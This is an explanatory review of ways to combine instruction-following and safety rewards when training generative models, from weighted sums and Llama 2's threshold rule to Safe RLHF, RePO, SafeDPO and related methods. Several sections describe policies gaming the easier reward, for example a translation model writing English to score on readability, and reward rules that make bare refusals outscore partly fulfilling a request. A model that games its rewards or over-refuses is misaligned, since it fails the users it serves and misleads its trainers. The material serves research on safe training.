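Voice imitation puts the two rewards in conflict. If a user asks for a message in a particular politician's voice, a closer imitation follows the instruction better but also makes deception easier. The words may be harmless in any other voice, so a safety score for speech needs to cover who the speaker sounds like.

AudioGuard's waveform part does this for the public figures on its list. It can't recognise a private person, such as the colleague in the earlier example. For private people, a developer could compare the generated voice with a reference recording, using a network that turns each voice into an embedding. High similarity would lower the safety score.

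Similarity alone doesn't make a clip harmful, because the person may have agreed to the imitation. Someone who is losing their voice to illness may want a synthetic copy of it. The clip doesn't show whether the person consented, so the developer has to document that separately and supply it to the safety scorer. As another check, Kang and colleagues suggest screening the recording a user uploads before the system copies the voice. This prevents some misuse without the need to judge each finished clip.

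### Harm from sound and picture together

Many video generators now produce sound as well. A video of a colleague eating lunch is harmless, and so is a recording of pigs, but using the recording as the video's soundtrack mocks the colleague. Separate safety scores for sound and picture could miss this, because both could be high.

In *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied such cases by giving 11,024 harmful requests to four audio-video generators. Three experts watched the 32,592 resulting clips with sound and judged each as a whole, considering, for instance, whether the speech changed the meaning of a visible action. A clip could count as harmful even if neither its sound nor its picture was harmful alone.

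The experts were unanimous on 96.26% of the clips, while three AI judges, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were unanimous on only 62.29%. The AI majority labelled 49% of the clips harmful, compared with about 76% for the experts. The experts knew which harmful scene each request was meant to produce, which may have helped them recognise it. But the researchers inspected the AI judgements and found that the judges had missed harm that came from sound and picture together, as well as harmful text and symbols in the video. The main results use only the experts' labels.

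Jiang and colleagues also trained a guardrail classifier, PerceptGuard, to detect such combinations. It checks the user's request, which can include text, pictures, sound and video, and not the finished clip. When the parts of a request are safe alone but harmful together, training adds this loss:

loss = max(0, 0.2 + highest risk score of any part − risk score of the whole)

If the parts have risk scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and the whole has 0.3, the loss is 0.1. The loss falls to zero once the whole reaches 0.4, so the model learns to rate the combination as riskier than its parts. Similar loss terms stop harmless parts from hiding a harmful one, and stop the model from treating every combination as dangerous. Together, these terms raised the share of harmful requests the model detected from 71.43% to 76.24%. Training it to explain its judgements and identify the type of attack raised the share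 to 86.06%. The final model wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless requests.

### Filtering and training

AudioGuard, OmniGuard and PerceptGuard are filters that can block a request or a finished clip without changing the generator. Training the generator with a safety reward makes it less likely to produce harmful clips.

None of the audio generators above was trained with a safety reward, and published examples of one trained for both prompt fidelity and safety appear to be rare or absent. For images, *ForceForget* (2026) trains a generator on a weighted sum of a safety reward and a fidelity reward, each first scaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers found that ordinary reinforcement learning with this sum was slow to remove harmful content, so they also added a small trainable component to the generator.

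A developer could try the same in audio with AQAScore as the fidelity reward and scores from a system like AudioGuard for safety. They would first need to convert the rules from "allow" or "block" into graded scores. For a rule that requires two warning signs, the safety reward could be one minus the smaller of the two scores. The fake election announcement, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, would then get a safety reward of 0.3, and the version in an unfamiliar voice would get 0.9. Alternatively, the developer could add a safety score to a selection method like that of Jung and colleagues, who note that their formula can take more than two scores. This would choose the safer clips without retraining the generator, but it fails if every candidate is harmful.

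## How do two scores become one training signal?

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to a single number for each output. A developer with an instruction-following score, h, and a safety score, s, therefore needs a rule for combining them. Three simple rules are:

- **Weighted sum:** reward = w × h + (1 − w) × s, where w is the share of the weight on instruction following.
- **Threshold rule:** reward = s if s is below a threshold t, and h otherwise.
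- **Product:** reward = h × s.

The table applies them, with w = 0.5 and t = 0.15, to the four earlier responses to a request for a poem mocking a colleague's weight.

| Output | h | s | Weighted sum | Threshold rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: demeaning poem | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B: teasing poem with no insults about the body | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| C: bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
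| D: polite text that ignores the request | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The teasing poem (B) comes first under all three rules, but only with these settings.

### The weighted sum

In a weighted sum, better instruction following can offset harm at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in instruction following offsets a loss of 0.1 in safety, however harmful the output already is.

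The weight on instruction following, w, determines which output gets the highest combined score. The demeaning poem scores 0.3 higher than the teasing poem on h and 0.8 lower on s, so it ranks above the teasing poem when 0.3w is greater than 0.8(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.73. When w is below 0.2, the polite but irrelevant text (D) scores highest.

No formula gives the right weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness, on the grounds that harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that can ask clarifying questions. Its training signal is a sum that includes a reward for safety and a penalty for over-refusal. When the two had similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers made the safety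 weight much larger.

Adding another reward also dilutes the existing ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, with separate prompts for each. It then adds a third reward that predicts whether a user will react with a heart emoji. At a weight of 0.3, this reward raised heart reactions by 28% in a live test, but the helpfulness and safety scores fell. Safety's weight was still 0.3, but its share of the total weight had dropped from 30% to 23%.

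### Penalising very low scores

A developer can keep the sum but make serious harm cost more. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed the idea from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a starving person than to a well-fed one. They transformed the raw harmlessness score r, which can be negative, before adding it to the helpfulness score:

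transformed score = ln(1 + r) if r is above 0, and 2r otherwise

Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 0. Without the transformation, both add up to 1. The transformation turns the −3 into −6, so the first response's total falls to −2 while the second's stays at 1. Above zero, the logarithm means that each further gain in harmlessness adds less to the total.

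Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small 2024 model, with and without the transformation, and a larger Gemma model compared the answers. Excluding ties, it judged the version trained with the transformation more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Without the doubled penalty for low scores, the policy became evasive and its helpfulness dropped sharply. The evidence comes from one small model and a judge from the same family.

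### The product

Multiplying the instruction-following and safety scores gives a response zero reward if either score is zero. OpenAI's safe-completions training, for example, gives an unsafe answer zero reward however helpful it is. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) similarly multiplies the reward by a format score, which is 0 if the response is malformed and 1 otherwise.

The reward for extra safety now depends on how well the output follows the prompt. Raising s by 0.1 would add 0.09 to the demeaning poem's reward, but only 0.01 to that of an output as unhelpful as the refusal. A policy therefore gains little by making a refusal even safer.

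But the product also gives the demeaning poem (0.09) and the bare refusal (0.10) almost the same reward. A developer who considers harm worse than unhelpfulness could square the safety score. The demeaning poem would then get 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009, while the refusal would stay at 0.10 and the teasing poem would still have the highest reward, at 0.49.

Both scores must be zero or higher, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward. Reward models trained on preference pairs can return negative numbers, so developers have to convert those scores first, for example with the sigmoid function σ from the Bradley-Terry model.

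### Llama 2's rule

Touvron and colleagues used a version of the threshold rule that also depends on the prompt. They tagged prompts that might draw out an unsafe response, and calculated the reward as follows:

reward = s if the prompt is tagged or s is below 0.15, and h otherwise

Here h is the helpfulness model's score. On risky prompts, the rule rewards only safety. On other prompts, an output only has to meet a low safety threshold, and extra safety beyond it adds no value.

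On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), and 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it (recall). At these rates, the threshold would catch 550 of every 1,000 unsafe responses and miss 450. It would also wrongly flag about 68 safe responses.

On a tagged prompt, the misses don't matter much because the safety score applies anyway. On an untagged prompt, the helpfulness score alone determines the reward for a missed response. If the demeaning poem got a safety score of 0.16 instead of 0.10, its reward would jump from 0.10 to 0.90, well above the teasing poem's 0.60. The 68 safe responses have the opposite problem, since they get a reward below 0.15 even when they are useful. The test set consists mainly of adversarial prompts, so the error rates on ordinary untagged prompts may be different.

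The request for a poem about a colleague's weight would probably have a tag. The rewards are then just the safety scores:

| Output | Reward on an untagged prompt | Reward on a tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A: demeaning poem | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B: teasing poem | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C: bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D: irrelevant polite text | 0.2 | 1.0 |

On the tagged prompt, refusing or ignoring the request earns the highest reward, and safely doing part of what the user asked earns nothing extra.

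Later systems also choose the reward by prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety reward on harmful prompts and a general preference score on harmless and ambiguous ones. This balanced safety and refusals better than using one preference score for all prompts. On safety prompts, *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains AI agents that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative score and gives safe answers a higher score the more helpful they are. Under such a rule, the teasing poem would score higher than both the refusal and the irrelevant text.

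### Why scales matter

The invented scores all run from 0 to 1, but real reward models rarely share a scale. A change of units alone can change which response scores highest, even if every judgment of harm stays the same. If the safety model scored from 0 to 10, the plain sums would be 1.9 for the demeaning poem, 9.6 for the teasing poem, 10.1 for the refusal and 10.2 for the irrelevant text, which would score highest. If only the instruction-following model used the 0-to-10 scale, the demeaning poem would score highest, with 9.1.

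What matters is how much a score varies between outputs. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work this out for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Flow-GRPO adapted for images. Developers with several rewards usually add them up before calculating each output's advantage within its group. If the rewards are unrelated to one another and the group is large, then

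correlation between one reward and the advantage = that reward's standard deviation / the sum's standard deviation

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) = 5.1. The first reward then has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage, and the second has a correlation of 0.98. If the first were the safety reward, it would have little effect on training, even with equal weights.

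Ichihara and colleagues saw the same thing in English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. A small Llama model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing a simple English sentence instead, which scored 0.99 for readability.

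Llama 2's developers also rescaled their reward, but for a different reason. After the rule selected a score p, they applied the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any value, and then standardised the results. Touvron and colleagues report that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the drift penalty.

This step came after the rule had chosen between the two scores, so it did not put helpfulness and safety scores on a common scale. The logit also stretches differences between scores near 1. The gap between safety scores of 0.90 and 0.99 becomes 2.4, larger than the 2.2 between 0.50 and 0.90. On tagged prompts, this strengthens the incentive to give a refusal with a nearly perfect safety score instead of a safe but less cautious answer.

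### Normalising each reward separately

A simple remedy is to standardise each reward before taking the weighted sum, as Jung and colleagues did for audio clips. Here, though, the average and standard deviation come from the outputs for a single prompt. For the four example outputs, the two standardised scores add up to −0.32 for the demeaning poem, 0.87 for the teasing poem, −0.43 for the refusal and −0.12 for the irrelevant text. These totals stay the same if either model switches to a scale from 0 to 10.

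In Ichihara and colleagues' translation test, the Llama model trained this way improved slightly in both readability, to 0.69, and accuracy, to 0.66. A judge model preferred its translations over those of the original model 68.8% of the time. The version trained on the plain sum was preferred over the original 35.6% of the time.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. Normalising each reward separately changes the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41, so passing both checks produces a stronger signal than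 passing one. The paper's method, also called GDPO, uses this separate normalisation and then rescales the combined advantages across the whole training batch.

Adding the rewards before normalising them works especially badly when they conflict, as instruction following and safety often do on risky prompts. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that opposing rewards can cancel out and leave a sum with very little spread. Dividing by that small spread then amplifies noise. For example, the demeaning poem has a total of 1.0 and the refusal 1.1. In a group of just these two, GRPO would push towards the refusal as strongly as if the gap were large, and a scoring error of 0.2 could make it push towards the poem instead. If the two rewards are normalised separately and weighted equally, they cancel exactly and the pair has no effect on the policy.

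Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on software tool use, mathematics and programming, but not on safety. In the tool test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The mathematics models had one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. On problems from the AIME competition, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. With GDPO, the model kept nearly all of its original accuracy while its share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 6.5%.

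GDPO also helps with images. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a checklist score for prompt fidelity with a learned preference score. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev on either score alone worsened the other, while training on both with GDPO improved both. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a similar method for image generators, Multi-GRPO, and gives safety as an example of a reward it could include.

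Separate normalisation has a serious drawback for safety because it can hide how much two outputs differ. In a group of two, the less safe output always gets a standardised safety score of −0.71, whether the scores are 0.10 and 0.90 or 0.98 and 0.99. A trivial difference between two harmless answers therefore counts as much as the difference between a cruel poem and a kind one. Standardising over a large and varied set of outputs, as Jung and colleagues did, would preserve more information about severity. Normalisation also does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing or determine what the weights should be, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out.

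### When one reward is easier to earn

Two rewards on the same scale have unequal influence if one is easier to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) studies a main reward for correct answers and a secondary one for short answers. A careful attempt at a hard problem might be correct 60% of the time, while a guess can be short every time. If each success is worth one point and no answer is both correct and short, the careful attempt earns 0.6 on average and the guess earns 1.

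The researchers proved that, in a simplified model of GRPO, any rule that treats the two rewards alike eventually leads the policy to the easier one, even if the policy starts out favouring the harder one. They found the same drift when the rewards were normalised separately. Lowering the weight on the easier reward often only delayed the drift. Liu, Dong and colleagues had a similar problem with their length reward. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long.

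Both teams had more success with a gate, which gives credit for the easy reward only if the output has also earned the hard one. Li, Woo and colleagues used brevity as the easy reward. Qwen3-4B trained with their gate solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the plain sum of the rewards. Its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on correctness.

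Neither team tested a safety reward, but the problem may well carry over, because a refusal earns a high safety score almost every time and a safe, faithful answer takes more skill. A developer could build the gate in either direction, here with a threshold of 0.5:

| Output | h counts only if s ≥ 0.5 | s counts only if h ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: demeaning poem | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B: teasing poem | 1.5 | 1.5 |
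| C: bare refusal | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| D: irrelevant polite text | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The first gate makes safety the priority, but the policy can still reliably earn 1.1 by refusing. If half of its attempts at a teasing poem were demeaning, attempting one would earn only 0.8 on average. The second gate removes the reward for refusing, but the demeaning poem then earns ten times as much as the refusal. Li, Woo and colleagues choose the priority automatically by training on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the policy least. This method identified the correctness reward in their tests, but how much a policy changes is a poor guide to whether harm matters more than usefulness. A developer could also use constrained training, which sets safety as a limit.

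### Pareto selection

Pareto selection avoids having to decide how much of one score is worth giving up for a gain in another. One output dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. The outputs that no other output dominates form the Pareto set.

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. It scored each image for beauty, human preference, prompt fidelity and positive emotion, gave dominated images a reward of zero, and trained only on the rest, the Pareto set, which made up about 20% to 30% of each batch of 256. All four scores rose steadily during training, whereas training on a weighted sum of the scores improved beauty but reduced positive emotion.

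None of the four rewards concerned safety, and in the running example the same rule would keep a harmful output. The demeaning poem stays in the Pareto set, along with the teasing poem and the irrelevant text, because no other output follows the prompt as closely. The refusal is dropped because the irrelevant text dominates it, being equally safe with a slightly higher h. Since an output can stay in the set by being best on a single score, a developer who wants to exclude harmful outputs has to remove them before selection.

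Stable Diffusion 1.5 is now old, but researchers have continued to develop the method. *POCA* (2026) uses Pareto sets to train models that generate images containing text, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) guides whole batches of images towards the best available trade-offs between rewards. Li, Woo and colleagues tested the second method on language models and found that it drifted towards the easier reward, as summing the rewards had.

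### Setting the weights at the time of use

All these rules fix the trade-off during training. A developer can instead train a policy whose trade-off can be adjusted afterwards. *Preference-Controlled Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Conditional Text Generation* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example for text, a model that takes a preference setting as an additional input. Changing the setting shifts the model's paraphrases and image captions between fidelity and variety.

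Parrot similarly starts each training prompt with a tag for one of its four rewards, and the images generated from that prompt train the policy on that reward. After training, using the fidelity tag alone produces more faithful images, using the beauty tag alone produces more beautiful ones, and using both balances the two.

Another method from 2023, which Li, Woo and colleagues list among existing approaches, trains a separate policy on each reward and then mixes their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

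mixed parameters = λ × parameters of policy 1 + (1 − λ) × parameters of policy 2

If one policy is trained for instruction following and the other for safety, a developer could try many values of λ without further training. However, λ mixes the policies' parameters, not their scores, so a value of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a result halfway between the two. The developer would have to measure h and s at each setting.

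Adjustable weights leave the value judgement to whoever controls the setting. That suits a choice between beauty and fidelity, which mainly affects the person asking. But the colleague in the poem has no say in the setting, so a developer might let users adjust style freely but keep the safety weight fixed or within a narrow range. If the setting is a tag in the prompt, the developer also has to stop users from typing or removing the tag.

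## What changes when safety is a limit instead of a score to be added?

In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on harm, and the training process adjusts the penalty for harm until the policy stays within that limit. With a weighted sum, the developer has to choose the penalty before training. Dai and colleagues brought constrained training to language models in *Safe RLHF*, and the other methods in this section build on their work or respond to it. The studies use rewards for helpfulness, not instruction following alone, and test language models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones.

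### A cost model with a meaningful zero

A limit on harm needs a scale with a fixed zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their cost model on both their annotators' harmlessness rankings and their safe-or-unsafe labels. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁ × c₁) − log σ(s₂ × c₂)

Here c₁ is the cost of the more harmful response, c₂ is the cost of the other, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with harm in place of quality. The other two terms treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero.

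Suppose the demeaning poem about a colleague's weight has a cost of +2 and the teasing poem has a cost of −1. The three terms of the loss are then 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which add up to 0.49. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but it gives the harmless poem a cost of +1 and raises the loss to 1.38. The label terms therefore keep zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless responses.

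Over three rounds of training, the cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly and gave 85% to 96% of responses a cost with the correct sign. The rankings also mattered, since training reduced harm much less when Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost.

### How training finds the price of harm

Ideally, no response would ever have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every response a policy might give, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. They used the Lagrangian method, which turns a limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The policy learns to maximise

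average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of harm and can't be negative. The training process updates λ along with the policy:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

The average cost is calculated over recent responses, and α sets how fast λ changes. In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was 0. With these settings, an average cost of 5 would raise λ to 1.05 in one step, and an average cost of −5 would lower it to 0.95.

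The table applies this to the four outputs from the earlier example, with invented costs. The last three columns show h − λ × c for different values of λ.

| Output | h | Cost c | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: demeaning poem | 0.9 | +2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −1.10 |
| B: teasing poem with no insults about the body | 0.6 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| C: bare refusal | 0.1 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
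| D: polite text that ignores the request | 0.2 | −2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.20 |

The demeaning poem scores highest when λ is below 0.1, and the teasing poem when λ is between 0.1 and 0.4. Above 0.4, the irrelevant text scores highest, because a cost below zero still raises the score. At any fixed λ, the objective is a weighted sum, but with a safety limit, λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls once the policy is under it.

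### The Safe RLHF experiment

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model that gave both harmful and harmless answers. In each of three rounds, the latest policy wrote three to six responses to each prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models and then the policy. From the second round on, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the data. They tightened the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two.

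Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final policy, Beaver-v3. In side-by-side comparisons by human evaluators, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which on the standard Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Some evaluation prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts, so the harmful share may be higher than 2.45% for new kinds of attack.

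The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did, according to GPT-4. The developer still has to choose the limit, but a limit such as "the average response should be on the safe side of the border" is easier to interpret than a weight of 2.

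### Why an average limit still allows harm

In the running example, a policy that always writes the teasing poem has an average cost of −1, safely below a limit of 0. The multiplier therefore falls until it reaches 0.1, where the demeaning poem and the teasing poem both score 0.7. A policy that writes the demeaning poem a third of the time and the teasing poem otherwise has

average cost = ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × (−1) = 0

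average h = ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.7

This policy meets the limit and scores higher than the 0.6 from always writing the teasing poem. If we ignore the drift penalty, it is the best policy the limit allows, even though one in three of its responses is cruel.

Tightening the limit to −1 would rule out this mixture, but the average also covers different prompts. If half of all requests are for recipes, and the answers to those have a cost of −5, the policy could write the demeaning poem every time and still meet the limit, with an average of (−5 + 2) / 2 = −1.5.

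Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this effect "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They demonstrated it with a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer.

### Penalising each harmful response

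Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), removes the credit for extra safety. The policy maximises

average reward − λ × average of max(c, 0)

A response with a cost of −10 now counts the same as one with a cost of 0, so it can't offset a harmful response elsewhere. In the example, the demeaning poem scores 0.9 − 2λ, and the other three outputs keep their h scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The teasing poem scores highest whenever λ is above 0.15, so a large λ no longer favours the irrelevant text.

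RePO raises λ, up to a cap, as long as the policy gives any unsafe responses, and never lowers it. In each batch, responses with a cost of zero or less train the policy on helpfulness alone, and the others train it on both helpfulness and cost.

Peng, Guo and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. They used Dai and colleagues' cost model both in training and to calculate the "safe by cost model" column. GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts.

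| Model and training | Change in helpfulness reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
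| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF brought the average cost far below zero on both models, but 9% and 23% of their answers were still unsafe by the cost model's standard. RePO did better on every measure. The Llama comparison is fairer because the Alpaca-7B comparison used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released. RePO aimed to make every response safe but did not succeed. The proof that its objective is equivalent to a limit on each response lets λ grow without bound, but in practice λ has a cap.

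It also matters whether the formula takes the average before or after the max. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a fixed λ and penalise max(average cost − limit, 0). Because the average comes first, the mixture with one cruel poem in three would incur no penalty. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, and argue that a strict limit on each response would make training brittle. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards of up to 10 and an ε of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. In practice they use a moderate λ, for which the proof allows a larger excess.

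*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies limits to individual examples in supervised fine-tuning. It lets an example exceed its limit but penalizes the excess.

### Putting the limit into the preference data

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the original goal that every response should be safe, and pursue it without a reward model, a cost model or reinforcement learning. They start from the policy that would be ideal under such a limit:

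probability of y ∝ starting model's probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) if y is safe, and 0 if it is unsafe

Under this policy, any safe response beats any unsafe one, and helpfulness decides between safe responses. The researchers build this ordering into the helpfulness pairs before training:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
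- If both are unsafe, the researchers discard the pair.

An annotator who looks only at helpfulness would prefer the demeaning poem to the teasing one, so this pair is reversed. The annotator would also prefer the teasing poem to the irrelevant text. That pair is kept, so the policy still learns that ignoring the request is worse than partly fulfilling it. The policy then trains on the edited pairs with DPO, which several of the audio studies also used.

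Kim and colleagues also add a margin, Δ, which pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart during training. *BSO* (2026) criticises the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best possible policy unchanged, so it affects only how training reaches that policy.

Their theory assumes that the starting model gives some minimum probability to safe responses for every prompt. It also describes an ideal policy, which gives unsafe responses zero probability. A real network trained on about 27,000 pairs can still give unsafe answers, especially to unfamiliar prompts. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues report safety of nearly 100%, "at the cost of conservativeness".

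### Allowing for error in the measured average

A policy may seem to meet an average limit only because the developer happened to test it on easy prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the policy on the rest, under a stricter limit than the real one. It then tests the policy on responses to the held-out prompts by calculating an upper bound on the true average cost:

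upper bound = measured average + t × standard deviation / √n

Here n is the number of test responses, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a 10% chance of error, t is about 1.3. The policy passes only if the upper bound is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the limit is 0 and the test responses have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 3. With 100 responses, the upper bound is −0.5 + 1.29 × 3 / 10 = −0.11, which is below the limit, so the policy passes. With 25 responses and the same average, the bound is 0.29, so the policy fails.

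In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row, so this is fair evidence that the rate is lower. But every policy passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches policies that break the limit. In another experiment, with one run for each limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits tried (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

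GPT-4 also compared how versions of Llama 3.2-3B trained with the two methods answered 100 prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful on 55 prompts and the Safe RLHF answer more helpful on 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29. The rest were ties.

HC-RLHF doesn't solve the compensation problem, because it also limits an average. A policy that wrote the demeaning poem 30% of the time and the teasing poem otherwise would have an average cost of −0.1. With 4,000 test responses, the upper bound on that average would be about −0.07, so the policy would pass.

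### Limiting the whole distribution of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses compensation with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD compares the new policy's costs with the starting model's, from the lowest to the highest. In principle, the new policy should do at least as well at every point, including on the most harmful responses, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

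To train the policy, the researchers turn this comparison into a number. They subtract the new policy's cost from the starting model's at each point, count any worsening as zero, and require the average improvement to reach a set minimum. The table shows a made-up example with three responses from each model.

| | Lowest cost | Middle cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1 | −1 | 2 |
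| New policy | −10 | −10 | 4 |
| Improvement counted | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The average improvement is 6, so the policy would meet a required minimum of 5 even though its worst response has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds in full only if no point gets worse. They report that this is typically close to true by the end of training. A developer can also give more weight to the highest costs. If only the worst third counted, the improvement in the table would be 0 and the policy would fail.

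The limit is also relative to the starting model. If that model writes the demeaning poem two thirds of the time, a policy that writes it one third of the time dominates it. When each model's responses are ranked by safety, the policy's are safer in the middle third and no worse in the other two. The policy therefore meets the limit even though a third of its responses are still cruel.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven versions of RAD, each weighting the costs differently. Their cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. The RAD version with equal weights scored 92%, one that focused on a single point in the distribution scored 88%, and the other five scored 94% to 97%. The version that counted only the highest costs scored highest, at 97%, but the reward model rated it less helpful than Safe RLHF. Three versions that put gradually more weight on high costs reached 96%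 and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

GPT-4o mini compared the responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. It rated one of these three versions less harmful on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%, with ties on the rest. It rated the version with equal weights less harmful on 38.0% and more harmful on 39.8%. The benefit seems to come more from the extra weight on severe harm than from comparing whole distributions.

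### Applying the limit during generation

All these methods change the policy's weights, so a new limit means new training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA), which leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off as it generates a response:

1. The model writes several responses to each of a small set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
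2. From these scores, a program estimates what the average cost would be at different values of λ. A higher λ never gives a higher cost, so a binary search can quickly find the smallest λ that meets the limit.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes several candidate responses and returns the one with the highest r − λ × c.

A developer who changes the limit only has to repeat the search for λ, but each answer then takes several times as much computation. The same score can also guide the model's choice of each word as it writes, though the theory covers only complete responses.

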